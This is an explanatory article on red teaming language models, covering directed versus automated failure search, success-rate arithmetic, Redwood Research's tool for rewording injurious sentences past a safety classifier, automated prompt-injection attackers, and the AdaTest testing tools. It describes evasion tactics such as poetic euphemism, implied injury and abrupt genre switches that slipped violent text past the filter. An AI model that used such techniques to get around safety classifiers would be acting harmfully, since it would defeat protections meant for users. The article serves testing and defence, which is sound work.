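# Human-directed and automated search for failures in language models

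## What it means to search a language model for failures

A language model produces text in reply to text, and nobody can list in advance everything that people will type into one. Developers therefore search for inputs that make it fail, so that they can fix the failures or at least assess them. This search is called red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a systematic process in which people look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and adds that in AI this often means looking for inputs that induce undesirable behavior. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse, but in 2016 hostile users found one the company had missed and got the bot to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.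 Microsoft then took it down.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website. The chatbot is the *target model*, meaning the model under test. The pharmacy can ask its staff to type in awkward questions, or it can have a second language model, called an *attacker model*, write them by the thousand. A *judge* then decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a pharmacist reading transcripts, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. A *problem domain* is a bounded area of possible failures, such as errors in children's doses or leaks of customers' prescription records. A *directed search* concentrates its tests in one chosen domain, while a *broad search* spreads them over many domains without choosing any in advance.

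The pharmacy can measure the results of its search in three ways. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the target model fails. *Diversity* is how much the tests or the failures differ from one another. Two hundred rewordings of one question about a painkiller have very little diversity, even if they all succeed. *Coverage* is the share of a stated list of domains or attack types that the search has tried, or for which it has found a failure.

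### Who does which job

Searching a language model for failures involves choosing where to look, writing the attack and judging the result. A person or a program can do each of these jobs, so the usual labels "human" and "automated" don't show who does which. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives typical definitions. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and assess the outputs. In automated red teaming, models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers sometimes grade the results. Mixed methods might start with prompts that people wrote and use a program to generate more. These definitions don't specify who picks the domains to test. At OpenAI, internal teams generally made a first selection beforehand, because they had already seen early test results, and outside experts then narrowed or widened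 it. The priorities included the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and leaned toward misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which people did all three jobs. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers, gave them a short list of example topics and otherwise let them choose their own. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers produced about 80% of them, so they made most of the choices about where to look.

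In the same year, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used models both to write test questions and to judge the answers. An attacker model wrote half a million questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. A person still wrote the one-line prompt that determined what kind of questions the attacker wrote, and adapting that prompt to a new kind of failure usually took a few minutes.

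Four years later, the automated systems are much larger, but the division of labor is often the same. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model at OpenAI mainly to carry out *prompt injection*, the planting of instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The training system gives the attacker a scenario, a place to put its text and a goal, such as stealing private data. The attacker drafts something, tries it on the target, revises it and submits a final version, which automated checks then score. OpenAI's researchers, not the attacker model, chose where to search when they built the collection of scenarios.

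Google's ASPIRE system also automates the choice (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026, *ASPIRE*). It first analyzes the target agent's tools and the places where outside text can enter. It then proposes combinations of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an entry point, tests them, and uses the results to decide what to test next. Fixed rules check whether the harm occurred, and a language model helps with ambiguous cases. Even so, people limited the search to prompt injection before it started.

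Nearly every search still depends on some human choices. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories. In their simulations, which used 22,500 attacks, changing the risk domain named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision and that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed."

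If a team has not thought about this choice, its software can determine it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources and points out that each has built-in assumptions about the threat. A tool that specializes in prompt injection is of little use for finding bad legal advice given to an honest user. Of the 23 resources, 18 could run tests directly against a target, and more than half of those 18 used AI models as judges to score the replies. None provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

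### What the numbers count

An attack success rate means little without its denominator. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) divides successful attacks by attempted attacks, and separately reports the share of search rounds that contained at least one success. Wallace and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works. These measures can give very different numbers for the same target. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply on any one try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

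Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023. An earlier study had reported that 31% of a set of supposedly harmful requests succeeded when each was sent once, undisguised. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests fifty times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of them produced at least one reply that counted as a success. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is approximate, but the second study did not use a cleverer attack. Methods with similar success rates can also require quite different amounts of effort. In a test of the model Llama Scout in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), one automated method succeeded 96% of the time and needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, while another succeeded 100% of the time and needed 9.4.

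A second weakness of success rates, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AutoPI*, is that they measure how often a target breaks but not in how many different ways. He and colleagues compared two versions of ASPIRE. The version that only followed up candidates from its initial analysis succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The version that only explored new possibilities succeeded in 40.0% of its tests but found 81. A developer who wanted a list of things to fix would have picked the wrong version by comparing success rates. Training an attacker model for success can make this problem worse, because the model may come to repeat a few attacks that work, a tendency known as *mode collapse*.

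Coverage is meant to catch the problem, and Damianakis and Psounis define it strictly, as the share of attack techniques on a published list that have succeeded at least once. The result still depends on how finely the list is divided. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents automatically, reached all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. But these categories and strategies form 108 possible pairs, and by that point attacks that came from the agent's surroundings had covered a little over 65 of them, or roughly 60%.

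### The arithmetic of directed and broad search

A simple product shows what a search can expect to find:

**expected failures found in a domain = number of tests × share of tests in that domain × failure rate there**

The concepts behind searching a language model for failures come from software testing. *STADS* (2018) summarizes a model by Duran and Ntafos that divides a program's possible inputs into subdomains. Each subdomain has its own chance of being tested and its own chance that a test there reveals an error.

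Suppose a pharmacy runs a broad search of 10,000 tests on its chatbot. Each test has a 0.5% chance of concerning doses for children, and the chatbot fails 2% of the tests that do. The expected number of these failures is 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 1. But each test has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, so the chance that the search finds no such failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The pharmacy could easily see no errors in children's doses and launch the chatbot.

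Suppose a pharmacist writes 500 tests, all about children's doses. The expected number of failures is 500 × 1 × 0.02 = 10, and the chance of finding none falls to about 1 in 24,000. The directed search should find on average ten times as many failures with a twentieth of the tests. The broad search would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one dosing error, while the directed search would need about 150.

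The chatbot also has a weakness that nobody suspected, which is that it gives wrong answers 20% of the time when customers mix two languages. The directed search puts no tests there, so the expected number of failures is 500 × 0 × 0.2 = 0, and running it for another year would not change that. If the broad search also put 0.5% of its tests in this domain, the expected number would be ten.

Which search does better therefore depends on where the failures are, which the pharmacy doesn't know beforehand. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, reach the same conclusion about driverless cars. They compare tests that engineers spread evenly over chosen categories of situation with tests that arise at random in ordinary driving. If all the failures are in one category, the engineered tests do better when that category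 is rare on the road, because random driving seldom reaches it. The engineered tests do worse when the category is common and most of them go to other categories.

A broad search by an attacker model samples whatever that model tends to write, whereas random miles of driving sample the situations that cars actually meet. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased attacker model will favor some topics and neglect others. The 0.5% in the example therefore depends on the attacker model, and it may be far from the share of real customers who ask about children's doses.

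Finding and fixing more failures does not always make a product safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each appear, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing those faults barely helps ordinary users. Rare failures matter more when the concern is misuse, because an attacker who learns of one can trigger it on purpose.

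### Skill, and mistakes by the judge

The failure rate depends on who writes the tests, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the domain. When Perez and colleagues used an attacker model without special training, 3.7% of its questions drew an offensive reply. After they trained the attacker with rewards for drawing such replies, the rate for the same chatbot rose above 40%. Some of that increase came from the attacker settling on one kind of question that worked, so the two rates come from different mixes of questions.

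In the pharmacy example, if an attacker raised the failure rate on children's doses from 2% to 20%, the broad search's 50 tests there would produce ten failures on average, as many as the pharmacist got from 500. A person can raise the rate too. A pharmacist who knows which drugs are dangerous in small overdoses will write harder questions than a web developer would. Feedback also helps. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker model broke more scenarios when it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next one than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The probabilities above assume independent tests, so they do not apply to an attacker that learns from earlier attempts.

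The judge's errors also affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write this rate as the true rate times the share of real failures that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless replies times the share of those that the judge wrongly flags. In one of their illustrations, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

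This problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pharmacy's automated judge catches 90% of real dosing errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. Of the 500 directed tests, about ten produce real errors, and the judge catches nine. It also flags about 25 of the 490 correct answers. The measured failure rate is then nearly 7%, although the true rate is 2%, and a pharmacist has to read about 34 flagged replies to find the nine real errors.

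## Tools that help a person edit an attack word by word

A pharmacist testing a chatbot on children's doses knows which mistakes would matter but still has to guess which wording will cause one. Software can help with this. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, built a tool that shows an attacker which words in a text most affect the target model and suggests replacements. The target was a small classifier that is now long out of date, so its failure rates are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because Redwood timed people making the same kind of attack with and without the tool.

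### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, and they chose one that ordinary readers can recognize. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. The team used GPT-Neo, an open model, and trained it further on fan fiction. They accidentally used only the alphabetical beginning of the archive, so the model often wrote about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

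A second, smaller model, the classifier, read all four sentences and gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the last one was to describe an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded that sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The classifier is the target model, and a failure is a sentence that describes an injury but gets a low score.

Only people could decide whether a sentence described an injury. The written definition covered anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a 2022 blog post about the project, the instructions were eight pages long and counted injuries to vampires but not to zombies.

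The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, each with a three-sentence opening and a new sentence. They then ran three rounds of *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that make a model fail, adding them to its training data with the correct labels, and training again. Each round used a different kind of attack.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it still described an injury. Daniel Ziegler, the project's lead, told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that a continuous score let people see whether a change was bringing them closer. A pass or fail result would not have shown this. The round added 1,492 snippets to the training data, and labelers judged 46% of them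 injurious.

In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' attacks from the first. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through, and people labeled those. Only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training data described an injury, but that is still about 2,600 real failures, compared with about 700 from the first round. People can also check a paraphrase much faster than they can write an attack.

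In the third round, contractors used the rewriting tool, which gave them a violent snippet to disguise, so they no longer had to start from scratch. This round added 4,904 snippets, of which labelers judged 62% injurious, or about 3,000 failures.

### How the rewriting tool works

The tool splits the snippet into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and marks the most influential ones in yellow. Inside the classifier, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. The tool calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small change in those numbers:

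**influence of a token = size of the gradient of the score with respect to that token's embedding**

Researchers call this a *saliency* score. It is only a rough guide to what to edit, because the size of a gradient shows that a token matters but not which replacement would help. The gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes in the embedding, whereas swapping one word for another is a large change.

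The contractor then clicks on a token, and a separate language model that specializes in filling in blanks suggests plausible replacements. The tool tries each one in the snippet, runs the classifier on the result and sorts the suggestions by how much they lower the score, with the largest drop first. The contractor can also click between two tokens to see words to insert.

The contractor looks through the list for a word that lowers the score a lot but keeps the injury. They can also type their own replacement. Then they pick another token and repeat until the score is low enough. The three jobs were divided as follows: Redwood had chosen the domain, the contractor and the software wrote the attack together, and the contractor judged each step. Other contractors later checked the finished snippets.

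The software cannot replace the judgment of the person using it. The Astral Codex Ten blogger tried the tool on a story about a plane that drops a nuclear bomb. A sentence in which a wizard makes the bomb fizzle out scored 47.69%, and changing "fizzle" to "shrink" reduced that to 34.02%. Taking the first suggestion for every highlighted word lowered the score to 2.62% but turned the sentence into nonsense. A real attack took more thought. The blogger described the explosion as an opening flower of light, which scored 37.91%, and then worked through the suggestions until the score reached 0.75%, just under the threshold of 0.8%. Some of the helpful changes, such as giving the aircraft grander names, had no obvious logic.

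### One snippet over 23 minutes

Ziegler and colleagues published the history of one attack on the classifier from the first round. In the original snippet, a man with binoculars loses sight of a possible survivor in rubble. In the new sentence, the narrator expects to search more than a hundred bodies in one building.

| Time | Edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Original snippet | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the beginning, such as a rifle in place of the binoculars | 0.27 |
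| 3:42 | Many suggested words throughout | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause, typed by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Many suggested words near the end | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | A new ending, typed by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggested words near the end | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | Small changes by hand | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | A longer ending, partly by hand and partly from suggestions | 0.002 |

The score fell by a factor of more than 300, but it rose twice along the way, both times after the editor had typed something by hand. The second manual edit repaired an ending that the suggestions had left garbled, and it raised the score about twelvefold. Two minutes later, new suggestions had more than reversed that increase. The sentence still mentioned a hundred rotting bodies, but it had become hard to follow and did not describe anyone being harmed.

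### How much time the tool saved

Redwood ran a small experiment in which contractors attacked two classifiers, the baseline and the one that had been through all three rounds. They worked with and without the tool. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | about 1.5 times |
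| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | about 1.7 times |

The intervals with and without the tool don't overlap for either classifier, so the tool very probably saved time. The size of the saving is less certain, especially for the second classifier, where the unaided time could be anywhere from about half an hour to over an hour. The difference between 1.5 and 1.7 is therefore too small to show that the tool helps more against a harder target. Contractors also said the work was significantly more frustrating without the tool.

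Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, whether or not the contractor had the tool. The tool offset most of that increase, since a contractor using it needed 26 minutes to beat the adversarially trained classifier, compared with the 20 minutes an unaided contractor needed to beat the original one.

The team had expected a bigger effect, having informally guessed before this experiment that word substitution made attacks about ten times faster. They had also compared the tool with a much weaker alternative, reading the filtered system's random output until an injury appeared. The baseline system let an injury through in about 0.003% of stories, so finding one that way would take around 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000, while 13 minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8.

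Most of this thousandfold saving came from giving the job to a person who was trying to cause a failure. At the same rate of pay, 20 minutes with only the live score would cost about $12, which is about 800 times less than random reading. The rewriting tool made the person about 1.5 times faster. Even the factor of 800 is not a like-for-like comparison, because contractors could write sentences that the story generator would almost never produce.

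After the experiment, the researchers still guessed that the speed-up would be much bigger for severe failures. Disguising an explicit death had taken them several passes and many word replacements, which would be very slow by hand. Their guess is plausible, but they never timed anyone looking for severe failures without the tool. They also didn't test the parts of the tool separately, so nobody knows how much of the time saved came from the yellow highlighting and how much from the ranked substitutes.

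### Borderline injuries and severe ones

Many of the contractors came from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. By its account, the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. Their first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. Two of the tactics that worked were describing an injury in poetic language and implying one. To imply an injury, they wrote that something had to happen to prevent it, then mentioned that it did not happen. Once a tactic worked, the team explored variations on it. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors used only a handful of strategies and had almost certainly missed others.

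Most of the attacks they found were borderline. The two people who labeled each test snippet disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks, compared with 0.39% of ordinary snippets. A mix-up had removed the "Unsure" option for the test data, so labelers had to answer yes or no in every doubtful case. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they targeted. The worst attack on the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst attack on the fully trained classifier only implied that a character's father had died in the past.

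Much of this is because Redwood had asked the contractors for the lowest possible score on a sentence that still counted as injurious. The easiest way to lower the score is to make the injury less pronounced, so the contractors wrote sentences that barely met the definition.

Researchers at Redwood used the same tool to look for severe failures and found some. Ziegler and colleagues report that one researcher, after about an hour of attempts, got the classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, a researcher found a similar failure in about 40 minutes, with a score of 0.10%. Most of the attacks that Astral Codex Ten describes open with a tender scene, put the violence into a few words and then switch abruptly to another kind of writing, such as advertising copy.

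Someone who knew the model well took forty minutes to find a severe failure, which is surprisingly close to the 26 minutes contractors needed, on average, to find a much weaker example. One success can't tell us how long it would usually take, but it shows that people could have found severe failures with the tool all along. Directing them to look for injuries had not been enough to lead them to the worst ones.

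This affected the training too, because the classifier had seen thousands of faint injuries and hardly any disguised explicit ones. It hadn't learned the faint ones well either. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labelers had judged about two-thirds of them injurious. The classifier became hard to beat only at the much stricter threshold Redwood used in its final tests, about 0.002. At that threshold it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which mattered little for stories because the system could generate another.

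### The automated attacker that failed

Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. Training the attacker required rewarding each success, but no program could reliably determine whether a sentence described an injury. The team therefore trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for snippets that the two scored very differently, because one of them had to be wrong.

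The classifier that gave the high score was often wrong. In those cases, the attacker had found harmless sentences that one classifier scored as violent, which did not help find missed injuries. The attacker also suffered from mode collapse. The team dropped the approach without measuring it carefully. Existing automated methods, which make small changes to a text until a classifier's answer flips, had the same problem, since a person still had to check whether the changed text described an injury. Ziegler added that many of these methods were "just not that good."

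Ziegler and colleagues also argued that such an attacker could not work well in principle. A language model that could reliably write injuries the classifier missed would have to recognize injuries better than the classifier did. The team could then extract that ability to build a better classifier. Filan objected that an attacker can be useful without being reliable. It might propose snippets from areas where the classifier is probably weak, and people's labels on those snippets would be new information. Ziegler agreed, and said the argument had perhaps been "a little bit overstated." He still held that an attacker with the same starting knowledge as the classifier and no extra data should not be able to produce failures reliably.

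That narrower claim depends on the attacker and the target knowing about the same amount. In practice, a judge can be much stronger than the target. One reader of Redwood's results gave a severe example to GPT-3, which recognized the injury when prompted to go through the text step by step. Redwood's researchers replied that this was unsurprising, because they had tailored the example to their own classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence of GPT-3's robustness, but it does suggest that a larger model could have done some of the checking. Later attackers trained by reinforcement learning, including GPT-Red, often pursue goals that a program can verify.

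### Redwood's later view of the project

In the 2022 interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing." The team had hoped to make the system far more reliable on ordinary stories, but adversarial training made no measurable difference there. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set of about 100,000 snippets.

In a blunter written retrospective, the researchers said they had fallen well short of their original aim, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. They said their first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They also did not think they had shown that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain the weak results.

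One of those choices was to update the target only once during the tool-assisted round, so a contractor who found a trick could keep using it for a long time. Retraining often on small batches might have taught the classifier each trick quickly and forced contractors to find new ones. The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement was shallow. The final classifier resisted most attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, but it may have learned to spot the tool's odd style without getting better at recognizing injuries. In hindsight, the researchers would also have rewarded contractors for severity and defined injury more narrowly, so that any failure in testing would be unmistakable.

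The researchers remained enthusiastic about the tool and thought they had made more progress on attack than on defense. Redwood then worked on the theory of *relaxed* adversarial training, in which an attacker can describe a situation where the model would fail without having to write an actual input. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that this work "didn't go anywhere."

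### Access to the target, and newer tools

Redwood owned the classifier it attacked, but an outside tester usually has less access. Gradient highlighting requires the classifier's weights. Ranking the substitutes requires only the classifier's score for each version of the text, because a separate model suggests them. The person can check the meaning without any access to the classifier.

A tester who can see scores but not weights can replace the gradient with *occlusion*, which means hiding each token in turn and recording how much the score changes. Occlusion is slower than the gradient, which takes a single calculation. Redwood's snippets could contain up to 256 tokens, so occlusion could take 256 extra runs of the classifier. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a system that offers both methods and displays each input token's influence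 on a model's output as a heatmap. A language model adds an explanation in plain words.

Many chatbots return only text, so the tester has no score to lower. A judge can rate each reply, but replies vary from one try to the next. Suppose one wording of a question to the pharmacy's chatbot produces a dosing error 1% of the time and another does so 2% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 2,300 replies to each wording to tell them apart reliably. Redwood's classifier could rank two wordings after scoring each once. Word-by-word editing therefore suits filters and other classifiers better than a chatbot behind a web page. A developer testing its own chatbot, however, can use the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad reply as the score.

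Several recent tools have some of the same parts but are designed to explain models. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, lists many that show the importance of each token and let users edit tokens and watch the effect. With *TokenScope* (2026), a user can click on a word in a model's output, see the top alternatives, choose one and have the model continue from there. The program keeps both versions for comparison. It is meant for studying how models write code, and it changes the model's output, whereas an attacker usually controls only the input. To turn such a tool into an attack editor, someone would have to add a measure of failure and sort the alternatives by it.

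Tools for attacking current models tend to help people with larger decisions than which word to use. *PersonaTeaming* helps people approach a generative model through a persona. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* helps an operator choose an attack strategy, refine it over several rounds and review the findings. AdaTest, from the same year as Redwood's tool, suggests whole tests on a topic a person has picked.

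## Tools that suggest tests while a person picks the topic

A person can choose a subject to test, have a language model suggest tests, and decide which ones to keep. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe AdaTest, a tool of this kind that they built at Microsoft Research. In their user studies, people found failures five to ten times faster with AdaTest than with tools modeled on existing ones.

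### How AdaTest searches a topic

A test in AdaTest is an input plus an expectation about the output. For a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, one test pairs the sentence "I am a racial minority" with the expectation that the label will not be negative. Each test gets a failure score, which here is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative." The score shows how close a passing test came to failing.

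AdaTest keeps its tests in a *topic tree*, which works like folders on a computer. A topic called "Sensitive" can hold subtopics on race and immigration, and each of these can hold tests and further subtopics. The person opens one topic, and the search then runs in a loop:

1. AdaTest picks about seven tests from the topic and lists them in a prompt.
2. A language model, GPT-3 in the experiments, continues the list with a new test. AdaTest repeats this until it has 25 to 150 proposals.
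3. AdaTest runs the proposals on the target model and sorts them by failure score, highest first.
4. The person reads the top few, keeps the ones that are valid and on topic, and may move some into new subtopics.
5. The loop starts again, and the tests that the person kept can now go into the prompt.

The seven tests largely determine what the model writes next. AdaTest chooses them one at a time, by a product of several factors:

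**priority of a test = failure score × topic membership × random skip × difference from tests already chosen**

AdaTest prioritizes tests with high failure scores because the aim is to get more tests like those. It heavily penalizes tests from outside the topic and tests in subtopics that the person has already explored. To keep the prompt varied, it adds some random noise to the scores, marks down each test with a probability of 25% so that the same high-scoring test doesn't get top priority in every prompt, and marks down tests that resemble those already chosen. The highest-priority test goes last because language models give more weight to the end of a prompt.

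Ribeiro and Lundberg demonstrated the loop on Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. They filled the "Sensitive" topic with older tests that had found no failures of this type in commercial models. In the first round of suggestions, the classifier labeled "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user ignored suggestions whose expectation was wrong, such as a sentence about being tired of being silenced, which is negative. The user then sorted the valid suggestions into subtopics on race and immigration. The immigration subtopic contained only borderline cases, but when the user opened it and requested more, the language model proposed variations that the classifier failed by a wider margin, including one in which the speaker is an undocumented new hire.

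The search can also start from tests that pass easily. One participant in the user study was looking for negative restaurant reviews that the classifier would label positive. The classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. The participant then accepted a suggestion that said the pizza wasn't any good, which scored 0.28, and one about Thai escargot, which scored 0.6. The next, "I didn't think the eggs were very good," scored 0.94. Ribeiro and Lundberg call this hill climbing, because each accepted test moves the next batch of suggestions a little closer to failure. Like Redwood's tool, the method depends on a graded score, since a pass or fail result would not show progress.

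With these tools, a language model writes nearly all the tests and a person judges them. The person also chooses the topic, though AdaTest can suggest names for new ones. If a topic is empty, AdaTest starts with tests from neighboring topics. A tree of topics and tests built for one model can also be reused on another. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran their tree on Google's sentiment classifier, most topics revealed failures immediately. The classifier passed all the immigration tests, but one round of new suggestions found failures there too.

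### The two user studies

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList, a 2020 testing framework that Ribeiro helped create. A CheckList user names an ability the model should have, such as handling negation, and writes templates, which are sentences with gaps that software fills in to produce many tests. The user has to imagine a failure before writing a template that could expose it.

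Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used to autocomplete text. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, and each task combined one model, one topic and one tool. Each task started with four tests that the model passed. The order of the tools was random, and the CheckList users got a matching web page that also showed live scores. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

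Many of the failures were ones that few people would think to look for. The classifier labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" as neutral. Earlier CheckList tests on similar topics had found failure rates of 4% or less in the same classifier, so a low failure rate on one set of templates was weak evidence of how it would handle similar sentences.

The other study compared AdaTest with a page modeled on Dynabench, a crowdsourcing platform where people write inputs to fool a model. Ribeiro and Lundberg made their version more responsive by updating the model's prediction with every keystroke. The participants were 24 Americans with no background in programming or data science, half of them progressive and half conservative. They tested Perspective, a filter that rates how toxic a comment is, by looking for political statements they would feel comfortable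 posting but the filter rated as toxic. They did this for both left-wing and right-wing opinions, playing a role when the opinions weren't their own.

Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as on the Dynabench-like page. However, they always spent five minutes on that page before their ten minutes with AdaTest, so they had already learned something about the filter. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that this learning could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, because people improved by that much on the Dynabench-like page between their first and second topics. With that deduction, AdaTest would still be about four times as fast.

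Six more people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements from their own side of politics. They approved statements by real members of their side twice as often as statements by role-players. AdaTest could produce plausible political opinions quickly, but people who did not hold those opinions were much worse at picking out the realistic ones.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also gave AdaTest to a team building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested its model with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found many new failures, including some of a kind they thought they had fixed. One member then spent about three hours training the model on failures and searching again after each round. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms, was about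 11 points higher than with the team's earlier GPT-3 data. The repeated searches mattered because fixes often caused new failures. For example, after learning to recognize passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week" as tasks, the model also flagged plain descriptions of events.

### Why AdaTest++ gave the person more control

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argued in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* that AdaTest gave the person too small a role. Once someone had written the first tests, the software suggested similar ones, but the person couldn't see what it treated as similar or direct it elsewhere. Writing those first tests could also be slow. The team made three changes in a new version, AdaTest++.

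A text box lets the person request tests in plain language, such as sentences about friendship. The topic tree stays on the screen and shows how many tests have passed and failed in each branch, so the person can see which areas need more work. A "Not sure" label sends a test to a separate folder for later. People often change their idea of what counts as a failure while labeling, and a forced choice between pass and fail hides this.

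The team then watched six researchers think aloud as they used the prototype to test a sentiment classifier. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They started from what they already knew, such as that language models often make mistakes with negation, or they found a failure and tried to work out its cause. One saw the classifier label a sentence about missing a best friend's wedding as positive, and suspected that it would miss any unhappy ending that followed a happy first half.

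Rastogi and colleagues turned these habits into five request templates for people with less experience. The person fills in the details and the model writes the tests:

- tests in a given style about a given subject, such as stereotypes about religion
- tests that use a particular phrase, with an example
- tests that follow a sentence pattern with a gap, such as an employee who tries hard but has some small fault
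- tests similar to a few that the person has selected
- a list of the kinds of test that a domain could contain

A pharmacist could use the sentence pattern to request a hundred questions in which a parent gives a child's weight in pounds and asks for a dose in milliliters. The list of test types instead helps the person decide where to look next.

### How people form and test hypotheses

Rastogi and colleagues based their design on *sensemaking theory*, which describes how analysts alternate between collecting evidence and revising their explanation of it. Applied to testing a model, the theory has four stages: finding a surprising output, grouping similar cases into a schema, forming a hypothesis about the cause, and assessing how much the problem matters. Their user study covered the first three stages.

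Six practitioners at a large technology company each used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier for bias about identity, with 13 topics, such as age and religion, already in the tool's topic tree. The other three tested a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. GPT-3 also wrote the tests that AdaTest++ suggested.

The people testing the bot had no list of topics, so they began with whatever came to mind. One saw a children's math textbook nearby and tried arithmetic. Another noticed that the bot sometimes repeated a question as its answer, and made a folder for such cases. That participant also suspected that the bot invented proofs, and used a sentence pattern to request questions demanding proof of true statements, then of false ones. In the other group, one person concluded that the classifier treated any explanation of a stigmatized situation as negative.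 The person had seen this in one topic and then wrote requests to check it in others.

Some participants looked only for evidence that they were right. One asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning the group was enough to change the label. Two people who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right, so the saved tests can't be used to calculate a failure rate for arithmetic, although each saved failure is still real. Some participants also had a hunch they could not turn into a request. The participant who had asked about Mormons said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere," while struggling to write neutral sentences about religion.

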